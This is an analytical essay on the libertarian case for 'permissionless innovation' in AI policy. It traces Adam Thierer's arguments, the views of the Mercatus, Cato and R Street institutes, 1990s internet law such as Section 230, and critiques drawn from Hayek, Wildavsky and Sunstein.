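# Permissionless innovation and libertarian think-tank arguments against AI regulation

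## What permissionless innovation means and who argues for it

Permissionless innovation is the view that people should be free by default to build and release new technology, and that harms should be dealt with by law once they appear. Three research institutes share this view in the American debate over artificial intelligence: the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. Their analysts oppose licenses for AI systems, most state laws aimed at AI, and special duties for the developers of the largest models.

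The writer most closely associated with the phrase is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has worked at all three. The central question in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) is whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy something new. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, they must, and they have to prove that the invention will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they don't need approval unless somebody makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) wrote that precaution treats an AI system as guilty until proven innocent, and that permissionless innovation does the reverse.

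The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for new products. Without that evidence, a product stays off the market if its developer must prove it safe, but can be released if objectors must prove it harmful. The choice of default therefore decides many cases before anyone has examined the product.

Thierer puts the burden on the objector mostly because he thinks people can learn about certain failures only through use and experiment. He applied this argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft study on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front. A rule written in advance, he argued, can forbid harmless things and still miss the harms that nobody foresaw. The losses from such a rule are also hard to see, because no one can point to a product that was never built. This is a good argument against trying to list every risk of a general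 technology beforehand, but it is much weaker where the first failure could be enormous and leave little chance to learn from it.

The contrast between permissionless innovation and precaution oversimplifies the debate. Thierer's version of precaution, which requires proof of no harm, is about the strictest there is. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which he quotes as the classic formulation, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. A government could satisfy that with a warning label. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer conceded that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest, and that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm. Two critics, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, complain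 in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* that some policymakers now use language that makes any precaution look like Luddism. Still, the strict version has defenders. Thierer cites the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who have written of "unlawfulness by default" for AI.

### The exception for catastrophe

The 2016 edition of Thierer's book added a section on when precaution makes sense, the question he had heard most often about the first edition. He argues that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when the harm is improbable, psychic rather than physical, distant, reversible or trivial. He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments rightly restrict. Even in the hard cases, he wants regulators to weigh benefits against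 costs before they act. He treats human cloning and genetic enhancement somewhat separately because their moral stakes make caution easier to defend.

How much this exception covers depends on whether a harm must have all five properties or only some of them. In a March 2025 interview, the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer joined the properties with "and". In the 2022 draft he joined them with "or", and added harms "directly threatening to life and limb". In that draft he counted autonomous weapons as meeting the test and allowed that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet it. A profiling program can wreck an innocent person's life, but it is not a catastrophe on the scale of loose uranium, so it meets the test only if one or two of the properties are enough.

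If all five conditions must be met, the exception covers only weapons and a few similar things. A disaster that is unlikely, or likely but ten years off, falls outside it however bad it would be, so this strict reading would not justify restricting AI over a modest chance of human extinction. Thierer also gives no number for "highly probable", so two people who accept his test can still disagree about nearly every borderline case.

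### Five policy tools and one hiring program

Much of the debate over AI law conflates measures that require quite different things of a company. An ex ante rule is a legal duty to meet before releasing or using a product. An ex post remedy is a legal response after harm, such as a lawsuit, a fine or a recall. Licensing is the strictest kind of ex ante rule. Soft law (standards, guidance, codes of conduct) has no legal force.

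Suppose a firm sells software that reads résumés and ranks job applicants. The software uses a general-purpose model trained by another company, a large AI developer.

| Policy tool | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Licensing | The vendor applies to an agency with evidence that the software works and does not discriminate, and cannot sell it until the agency approves. |
| Other ex ante rules | Nobody needs approval, but the vendor or the employer must do something before use: compare results for men and women, write an impact assessment, or tell applicants that software will rank them. |
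| Frontier-model mandates | The vendor and the employer owe nothing. The developer of the underlying model, if it is among the most advanced of its time, must test it, publish a safety plan or report incidents. |
| Liability after harm | The vendor may sell at once. A rejected applicant can later sue for discrimination, the employer can sue over broken promises, and a consumer-protection agency can act on false claims about accuracy. |
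| Soft law | Nothing is compulsory. The vendor may follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or pay for a private audit. |

Each row has a real example. Thierer's 2023 paper mentions Andrew Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for Algorithms", named after the agency that approves new drugs, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. That bill would have made large companies assess automated decisions with serious effects on people's lives and file the results with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a frontier-model mandate.

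Thierer tends to treat the first two rows as one thing. He fears that paperwork requirements will grow until they hold up new products, and his evidence is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, under which federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions. The statements were at first a few pages long. By the figures he cites, they now average more than 600 pages, before appendices, and take four and a half years. The warning is fair for any law that makes a company finish an assessment before it can release a product. It applies poorly to a duty to file a report, since an agency that only receives a report cannot delay anything. Frontier-model mandates fall partly outside his division, because a duty to publish a safety plan before release is ex ante, but a duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong.

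After-the-fact remedies also run into trouble with the hiring program. Thierer argues that the prospect of lawsuits pushes firms to make products safer over time. This is plausible for a car with bad brakes, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, and she cannot see how it ranked anyone else. Without some duty to disclose or keep records, the vendor may have no lawsuit to fear. Thierer partly answers this problem, because in 2016 he accepted transparency rules as the form of regulation to try before more restrictive ones. A modest rule of that sort, set in advance, would make lawsuits a more effective remedy.

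He looks mainly to soft law to fill the gaps. He noted in 2017 that federal agencies under President Obama had already relied on voluntary codes and negotiated best practices for drones, driverless cars and facial recognition. He thinks hard law moves too slowly for such technologies, and that soft law is flawed but better than the alternatives. The objection is that a voluntary code binds only those who wish to follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warns of a decade of voluntary commitments that ends without enforceable accountability.

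### The law that Thierer would keep

Thierer wrote in 2016 that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position", and he listed the existing rules he would rely on. Injured people can sue for negligence, defective design or failure to warn. Customers can enforce contracts. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, including much of what people ordinarily call fraud. Under the FTC's own policy, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. In his 2023 paper, Thierer adds the power of agencies to recall dangerous products.

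Anti-discrimination statutes do not appear on either list, but the same reasoning covers them. An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program did the sorting, even if the law never mentions AI. Supporters of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, often try to include this idea in their bills by exempting "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* warns that experts agree on little about what the phrase means, beyond a law that does not single out AI. Such a bill would presumably leave a general discrimination statute in force, but it might well displace a statute on discrimination by hiring software.

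Thierer's support for liability has limits too. In the 2016 book he defended the federal law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and he described attempts to hold platforms responsible as precautionary thinking. In 2023 he complained about both compliance costs and "ex-post liability threats" to AI developers. One can defend a distinction between suing the person who did the harm and suing a company in the middle, but a critic can reasonably ask how much "wait for the harm, then go to court" can achieve if the defendant with the money has immunity.

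### Mercatus, Cato and R Street

The Mercatus Center is a research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Its *History and Timeline* traces the center to 1980, when Richard Fink, then a professor at Rutgers, brought his Center for the Study of Market Processes to the university. Its scholars work in the tradition of economists such as Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan, and they tend to ask what regulators can know and what incentives regulators face. On AI, *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026) favors accountability after the fact and warns against early licensing and rules that attach to models. It names Ryan Hauser as a leading author and lists labor markets, firm structure and state capacity as research subjects. The technologist Matthew Mittelsteadt worked at the center on the design of AI regulation and on cybersecurity, according to his Mercatus staff profile, *Matt Mittelsteadt*.

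The Cato Institute, founded in 1977, is the most plainly libertarian of the three and covers the widest range of issues, from immigration and criminal justice to free speech. It approaches AI from the view, expressed in the Cato Event Podcast's *AI*, that a new technology, however transformative, is no reason to abandon long-standing policy principles. Its recent writing varies in tone. In September 2026, Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, expressed a libertarian's suspicion of any cause that suddenly makes everyone passionate. Six weeks later, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw room for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns", because Congress was keen to regulate and the president was likely to veto heavy regulation.

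R Street is the youngest. Eli Lehrer and colleagues founded it in 2012 after leaving the Heartland Institute, another free-market group. It works closer to the legislative process than Mercatus does, through testimony, comments to regulators and coalition letters. Thierer is its main author on AI. In his testimony *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he urged Congress to set a national AI framework promptly. Other testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, described American developers as squeezed between European rules and those of states such as California. He wants Congress to legislate, largely to hold the states back. He and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligent AI in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026). Thielman has also criticized Republican restrictions. In *What the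 Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), he called the Trump administration's bans on foreign-made communications equipment and drones economically disruptive and poorly matched to their stated security purpose.

The three institutes differ more in method and tone than in doctrine, and Adam Thierer's career helps explain why. He went to the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market group in London, in 1991. He was later a fellow in economic policy at the Heritage Foundation, director of telecommunications studies at Cato, and president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation. The Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* profile lists him there from 2010 to 2022, and he then moved to R Street. Mercatus published *Permissionless Innovation*, Cato published his next book on the theme in 2020 while he was on the Mercatus staff, and his 2023 paper for R Street cites the Mercatus book for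 its central idea. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he was also writing with someone outside the three institutes, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. People who share a conviction naturally hire and publish one another, which doesn't make the conviction wrong. But when all three institutes oppose the same AI bill, it would be a mistake to count that as three separate judgments.

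## Internet policy in the 1990s

R Street bases much of its case for how Congress should treat AI on the internet policy of the 1990s. In his 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, Thierer said that Congress and the Clinton administration had let digital technologies be "born free" and asked for similar treatment for AI. The phrase refers mainly to a 1996 telecommunications law that included a liability shield for websites, a 1997 White House strategy paper, and a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes.

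### The "Magna Carta" and the Telecommunications Act

In August 1994 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, which Thierer later led, published an influential early manifesto for this outlook, *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided economic history into three waves, based on farming, factories and knowledge, and argued that laws from the factory age were holding back the third. They credited the spread of personal computers largely to the government staying out of the market. They proposed removing barriers to competition and massively deregulating telecommunications and computing.

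They still wanted an active government, and wrote that the transition would need "a level of government activity not seen since the New Deal". The government's most urgent task, they said, was to define property rights in the airwaves, software and information. In telecommunications, they wanted antitrust law to replace controls on prices and on who could enter the market. They argued that such controls make sense where a natural monopoly accepts price limits in return for an exclusive franchise, but would keep out newcomers and their inventions once several companies could serve the market.

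The Telecommunications Act of 1996 only partly deregulated telecommunications. In his 2025 testimony, Thierer cites its ban on state and local rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services, and its instruction to regulators to hold back in some cases where this would help competition. But the Act also used regulation to create competition, by requiring the established local telephone companies to connect with their new rivals and lease them parts of their networks.

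### How Section 230 works

The best-known part of the 1996 Act is Section 230, which protects online services from lawsuits over users' posts and which Thierer defended in his 2016 book. It grew out of a conflict between two court rulings on defamation. A newspaper can be liable for a libel in its pages even if no editor knew it was there. Booksellers are normally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the libel in a book they sold. Courts had to decide which of the two an online service resembled.

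In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe, treating it like a bookseller. CompuServe carried a newsletter accused of defaming a competitor, but another company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it was posted. The Digital Media Law Project quotes the court's comparison of CompuServe to a "public library, book store, or newsstand".

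In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state court considered whether the online service Prodigy was legally responsible, as a newspaper would be, for what its users posted. A user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. (The brokerage's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and let its "board leaders" delete messages. Ain (1995) held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, even though its users were posting 60,000 messages a day. He rejected the worry that other services would stop moderating to avoid liability, because he expected customers to pay enough for moderation to cover the added legal risk.

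Under the two rulings, a service that never looked at its users' posts was fairly safe, while one that removed some of them could be liable for everything it missed. Congress wanted services to filter pornography and abuse, so it passed a law reversing the result in Prodigy's case. The law's heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects that purpose.

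Suppose that a restaurant owner sues a review site over a customer's false claim of food poisoning. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Section 230* (2024), a court applies three tests:

1. The defendant must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service". A review site is one.
2. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. This one does, since the owner is suing over the site's display of the review.
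3. Somebody else must have provided the information. The customer wrote the review, so the suit against the site fails, though the owner can still sue the customer.

If the site's own staff had written the false sentence, the site would fail the third test and the suit could go ahead. A separate clause protects the site when it removes material in good faith. The law doesn't block federal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims, and since 2018 it hasn't blocked certain sex-trafficking claims.

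The statute mentioned only publishers and speakers, which left open whether an online service could be liable as a distributor, as a bookseller can be for continuing to sell a book after learning that it contains a libel. Kenneth Zeran, a sympathetic plaintiff, raised the question in a lawsuit against America Online (AOL). In April 1995 somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Zeran's telephone number. He called AOL repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing, and within five days he was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He argued that AOL was at least liable as a distributor once he had warned it.

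Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected the argument that distributors could still be liable for defamatory posts after being notified of them. He reasoned that distributors are one kind of publisher in defamation law, so Section 230 covers them too. He also thought that liability after notice would defeat the law's purpose, because anyone could complain about a post they disliked, and a service facing thousands of complaints would find it safest to delete all the posts in question. Other courts widely adopted his reading. *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), an article in the *Journal of Internet Law*, argued that the court had read the statute too broadly, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020.

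His practical argument was right about the incentive but probably overstated the burden. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress chose roughly the system he had warned against, under which a hosting service keeps its protection from copyright damages only if it promptly removes infringing material after a proper notice. Some copyright holders have misused these notices to get lawful material taken down. Still, the large online services grew under that law, so a duty to respond to complaints did not make hosting impossible.

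In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits they should eventually win. Section 230 still protects companies in ordinary cases. In September 2026 a judge relied on it to dismiss claims against Google over fraudulent apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360, *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

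### The 1997 Framework and the tax moratorium

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the document that Thierer most often holds up as a template. It has five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself where appropriate.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
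3. Where governments do need to act, they should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment.
4. Governments should recognize what is unusual about the internet, and shouldn't assume that rules for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
5. Governments should make online commerce easy across borders, under consistent principles.

The administration argued for restraint partly because business models were changing so fast that rules aimed at a specific technology would probably be out of date before they became law. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the Framework's principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). That gave the Framework some force inside the executive branch, but it could not bind Congress or the states.

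The Framework was also less hands-off than its first two principles suggest. The administration still wanted government to protect competition, intellectual property and privacy, and to prevent fraud, and it was already drafting copyright legislation. On privacy it preferred industry codes, but it warned that the government might have to step in if companies did not promptly address the collection of data from children.

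The administration opposed new taxes on internet commerce and asked the states to work out a simple common approach. Congress went further with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce more than once or more heavily than other commerce. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The ban did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax. The Act is the decade's closest precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws, since it too began as a fixed-term limit on the states. But it covered only taxes, so states could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and personal injury against internet companies.

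### How unregulated was the early internet?

Libertarians are right about the part of the internet that most people saw. Nobody needed a license to open a website, and Congress never set up a federal internet commission. In Section 230, Congress declared a policy of preserving a free market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

The Clinton White House acknowledged in the Framework that government had helped finance the internet's early development, though it credited the private sector with most of the later expansion. The Defense Department's research agency funded the ARPANET, the internet's main forerunner, from 1969. The National Science Foundation then funded a national backbone and kept most commercial traffic off it until the early 1990s. Both sides can use this history, because public money built the network but commerce flourished on it only after the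 government relaxed its own restrictions.

Telephone regulation mattered even more for the first commercial providers, because their customers dialed in over telephone lines. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission separated basic transmission, which it regulated, from "enhanced" services that used computers to process information, which it left largely alone. Telephone companies had to sell transmission to independent enhanced-service providers on the same terms they gave their own. The commission also exempted those providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid for access to local networks. An internet provider could therefore rent local business lines at a flat rate, and its customers could often stay online for hours for the price of a local call.

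Companies like AOL could start without a regulator's approval partly because regulation stopped the telephone company from refusing them a line or charging them whatever it liked. A libertarian can fairly reply that these rules only corrected an earlier government mistake, since regulators had protected the telephone monopolies for decades, but the early internet was still regulated.

Congress also passed binding internet laws in the same years. The 1998 copyright act banned tools for breaking copy protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 set an ex ante rule requiring websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. The same spending package included the Internet Tax Freedom Act and a criminal ban on commercial web material "harmful to minors". The ban still appears in the U.S. Code, with penalties of up to six months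 in prison and a $50,000 fine.

Courts blocked the ban, and it never took effect. In 1997, the Supreme Court had already struck down the main indecency provisions that Congress had passed alongside Section 230. Some of the internet's early freedom therefore came from judges who overruled Congress under the First Amendment, although Thierer attributes it to "wise bipartisan decisions that Congress made".

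### The 1990s as a model for AI

In his 2025 testimony, Thierer argued that the United States would not have become the leader in digital technology if "50 State Computer Bureaus", or one powerful Californian commission, had licensed computing. He urged Congress to "work the same magic" for AI. The 1990s offer some support for his approach to designing AI law, though whether the decade's policies caused the American lead is a separate question.

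An online chatbot, like a website in 1997, usually serves customers in every state, so conflicting state rules could burden its provider in much the same way. The Clinton administration's point about timing also applies to AI, since a rule tied to the technical details of today's models may become outdated. But that is as much a reason for rules that lawmakers can easily revise as for having no rules.

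Thierer's other precedents for overriding state law, federal statutes on airlines, railroads and medical devices, support his case less well. Congress did deregulate airline fares and routes, but it gave federal officials authority over rail safety, and the riskiest new medical devices need federal approval before sale. The rail safety and medical device laws are therefore precedents for a single national rule but not for light regulation. Thierer partly answers this by proposing that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money if Congress agrees.

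Section 230 fits AI worst. In 2024 testimony, Thierer said it was unclear whether the law covers generative AI, but he thought that it should and that Congress would ideally extend it. The third test, that somebody else provided the information, is hard to meet because a chatbot composes its own answers. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it would be no defense for content that ChatGPT creates. *Does Section 230 Protect AI?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Cox and concedes that the shield may not apply in most cases, but argues that courts should work out the details. Some cases are unclear, such as when a chatbot repeats a defamatory web page word for word.

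Extending the shield to chatbots would also weaken ex post remedies more than the original law did. In Zeran's case, whoever wrote the posts remained liable, at least in principle. If a chatbot invents a libel, there may be nobody to sue except the company that runs it. For now, companies have to answer such claims in court. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal reports in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*.

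The harms at issue in the 1990s were also mostly smaller. The Framework dealt largely with fraud, piracy, privacy and offensive material, which courts and agencies can usually handle one case at a time. The administration did see strong encryption as a danger to national security, and it loosened export controls on it but did not abolish them. The decade therefore gives little guidance on a technology that might cause a catastrophe, and its one security precedent supports some restriction.

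Thierer's version of the policy model also has no equivalent of the telephone rules. A startup that builds its product on another company's AI model generally has only a contract to rely on, and the supplier may be its competitor. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, but a firm that needs the most advanced models must usually get a private company's permission.

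## From internet policy to a general rule for new technology, 1988–2016

By 2016 Thierer was recommending the default from 1990s internet policy for drones, driverless cars, medical devices and 3-D printers as well, and he saw no reason to confine it to the information sector. He took much of the supporting theory from older work on economic planning and industrial safety.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

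The oldest part of that theory comes from Hayek's (1945) argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He started from the fact that nobody has all the information needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. These facts change daily, and statisticians lose them when they group unlike things together. A central planner cannot collect them in time, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

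That man learns through prices what he needs to know about everyone else. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and thousands of people use less tin without knowing which happened.

Hayek's argument implies that officials cannot know in advance who will find a good use for a new technology. The argument is less convincing about dangers. Whether a solvent causes cancer is a scientific question, and Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody must still choose them. Prices also leave out costs that neither buyer nor seller pays, such as the damage when a factory pollutes a river. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that a ban on certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition. His argument gives libertarians a strong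 reason to oppose letting officials plan how people use a technology, but a much weaker reason to oppose safety rules.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended the argument to danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988), the book Thierer relies on most for his account of trial and error. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he defined anticipation as an effort by a central mind to predict and prevent damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared. A government that forbids the sale of a drug practices anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

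On Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organization, which people can use against dangers they did not foresee. The Wildavskys cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a middle-aged factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If so, a costly safety rule could shorten lives by making people poorer. But poor health also lowers income, so estimates of this kind can easily overstate how much income improves health.

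Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", under which the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. An economy adapts because badly run firms fail, so a government that rescues all of them weakens the economy. But according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it, and resilience where either kind of knowledge is missing. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if it were so precarious that a slight error could spread into catastrophe.

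Short, a sociologist, thought Wildavsky had given the wrong explanation for rising safety. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society kept getting safer even as new hazards arrived, the benefits of new things must exceed their dangers. Short replied that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only recently discovered, often through public-health monitoring that governments had set up in anticipation of trouble. Some of the safety Wildavsky credited to trial and error therefore came from anticipation, the strategy he distrusted.

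Short also pointed out that backup systems protect people only if they fail independently, and that in a tightly connected system one failure can set off the next. He thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to fairness, because the people who suffer from an error may not be the ones who gain from the experiment. Even a sympathetic review, Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, acknowledged that some of the people who explore the unknown "come to grief". Such harm is harder to accept when it falls on people who did not choose the risk.

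Wildavsky's view of the courts is a problem for Thierer, who relies on lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. Wildavsky complained that American injury law had become anticipatory. Courts had moved from negligence, where an injured person must show carelessness, toward strict liability, where a defendant can owe damages without having been careless. He thought fear of lawsuits was keeping useful products off the market, much as regulation would. Short answered that the older law had often been callous toward injured people, and that even the newer law did little about injuries that take years to appear.

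Libertarian reception of the book was mixed. A reviewer in the Cato Institute's journal thought the distinction between anticipation and resilience was commonplace among risk professionals. The reviewer also thought that Wildavsky's neglect of advances in medicines and diagnostics weakened his complaint that exhaustive testing delays good drugs.

### Postrel, Cerf and the phrase itself

Virginia Postrel, then the editor of *Reason*, turned this theory of risk into a theory of politics in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Her "dynamists" see progress as a decentralized process in which people make mistakes and correct them. Their opponents are reactionaries, who want to restore or preserve a past, and technocrats, who want to direct change according to a plan. Thierer adopts this division and treats the precautionary principle as the tool that both reactionaries and technocrats use.

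Postrel's scheme explains why some conservatives and progressives join forces against a new technology. It fits narrower disputes poorly, because a toxicologist can want a new chemical tested without longing for the past or having a plan for the future. Postrel wanted general rules that let people act on their own knowledge, make enforceable promises and criticize each other freely.

Thierer took the phrase "permissionless innovation" from the internet's engineers. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic standards and later joined Google, used it in *Keep the Internet open* (Cerf, 2012), a *New York Times* article from May 2012. Cerf opposed a plan to extend the powers of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to the internet. Each of the agency's 193 member countries had one vote regardless of its human rights record, and several authoritarian governments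 reportedly wanted to ban online anonymity. Cerf credited the internet's success to companies, universities, civil society and voluntary standards bodies working together while governments mostly stood back.

Five years later, Cerf used the phrase in the dispute over net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites. Most libertarians opposed the rules, as did Ajit Pai, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In Business Insider's *The Googler known as the 'father of the internet' defends an institution*, Cerf defends the open internet, without naming Pai, by recalling that Google's founders needed nobody's permission to start their service. Thierer's definition concerns only the permission of public officials, but on this view a company that owns the network can also withhold permission, and a regulation can keep innovation permissionless,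 as the telephone rules had done for the first internet providers.

### The technopanic thesis

Thierer's theory of why people demand precaution came before his book. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a medium or technology, especially one that young people use. He adapted the idea from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who had studied "moral panics" in the 1970s.

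The article breaks an appeal to fear into steps. Somebody describes a frightening outcome, claims that a certain act will bring it about, and concludes that people must not do it. In Thierer's main example, violent video games will make children violent, so children must not play them. He gives four replies:

1. Researchers dispute whether the games cause violence at all.
2. A violent child's family or mental state may explain more.
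3. Children react differently to the same game.
4. Even if some children are at risk, parents can screen games or talk about them, so a ban does not follow.

Thierer adds the concept of "threat inflation", which he takes from studies of foreign policy. It means raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify, and he applies it to warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor". He attributes the demand for such warnings to nostalgia, to older people's unease with what the young enjoy, and to the fact that bad news sells. He also blames companies that exaggerate a danger and then sell protection against it.

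His four replies are good tests of any alarming claim. But calling a fear a panic assumes that it goes beyond the evidence, which is usually the point in dispute. Thierer also draws his history largely from scares over comic books, films and games, where the alarm mostly faded. People who warned about asbestos, leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be right. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, and judged only four to be cases of needless regulation. Both are sympathetic to precaution, and they did not study media scares, where Thierer's case is strongest. Still, past scares about entertainment are little help in judging warnings about chemicals or AI, though *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) later proposed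 using them to judge warnings about AI.

### From the internet to physical products

*Permissionless Innovation* brought these strands together in 2014, and the 2016 edition added more case studies. Thierer's best example of a rule that causes unseen losses is the early ban on commercial use of the internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described sending commercial email over the ARPANET as both antisocial and illegal. Nobody could see what the ban had prevented until the government lifted it. Thierer suspects that similar losses are common in medicine and transport.

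In medicine he cites the genetic-testing company 23andMe. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop marketing health information with its $99 home test. The agency feared, among other things, that a false result about breast-cancer genes could lead a woman to have needless surgery. A surgeon would normally order a second test first, which makes that less likely. There is no such safeguard for a woman who is wrongly told that she is clear, and she may skip the screening that would have saved her. Bad websites rarely do this kind of harm, which is the main reason not to simply apply a default that worked for websites to medicine.

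Thierer also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who called health "a painful business to be in" because of regulation. Brin's remark is fair evidence that the rules discourage companies from entering the field, but it does not show whether patients are worse off. Thierer accepts caution that families, firms or professions choose for themselves, but objects to laws that impose one level of caution on everybody.

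### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle has no single text. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In January 1998, environmentalists, scientists and lawyers meeting at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin went further, dropping the reference to cost and writing that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Thierer had some basis, then, for treating precaution as a demand that inventors prove their case. But the Wingspread group set no standard of proof, and it also called for a democratic process and for considering all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

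San Francisco adopted a version of the precautionary principle in 2003 that resembles the Rio text without the word "cost-effective". The Econlib article objects that such a principle excuses officials from asking whether a rule's health benefits exceed its health costs. But the city's text, as quoted there, says only that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason for delay, so officials can still compare costs and benefits. Burnett, a policy analyst, argues more persuasively that a principle this vague leads to arbitrary regulation. Two agencies could apply the same words to the same product and reach opposite decisions.

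The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every available choice because every choice carries risks. An agency that approves a drug quickly may harm the patients who take it, and an agency that delays may harm the patients who go without. A rule against creating any risk of harm therefore forbids both approval and delay. *The Problems with Precaution* (2011) quotes Sunstein's verdict that the principle is "deeply incoherent". He argued that people think it gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The criticism does not apply to the weak version, which he accepted. It does apply to permissionless innovation if someone treats that as an absolute rule, since it would ignore the risks of release as completely as strong precaution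 ignores the risks of delay.

### Catastrophe and ruin

Sunstein supported some precautions against catastrophe. He proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle," under which officials who cannot say how likely a disaster is may reasonably guard against the worst outcome, provided that the precaution does not cost too much or create comparable dangers.

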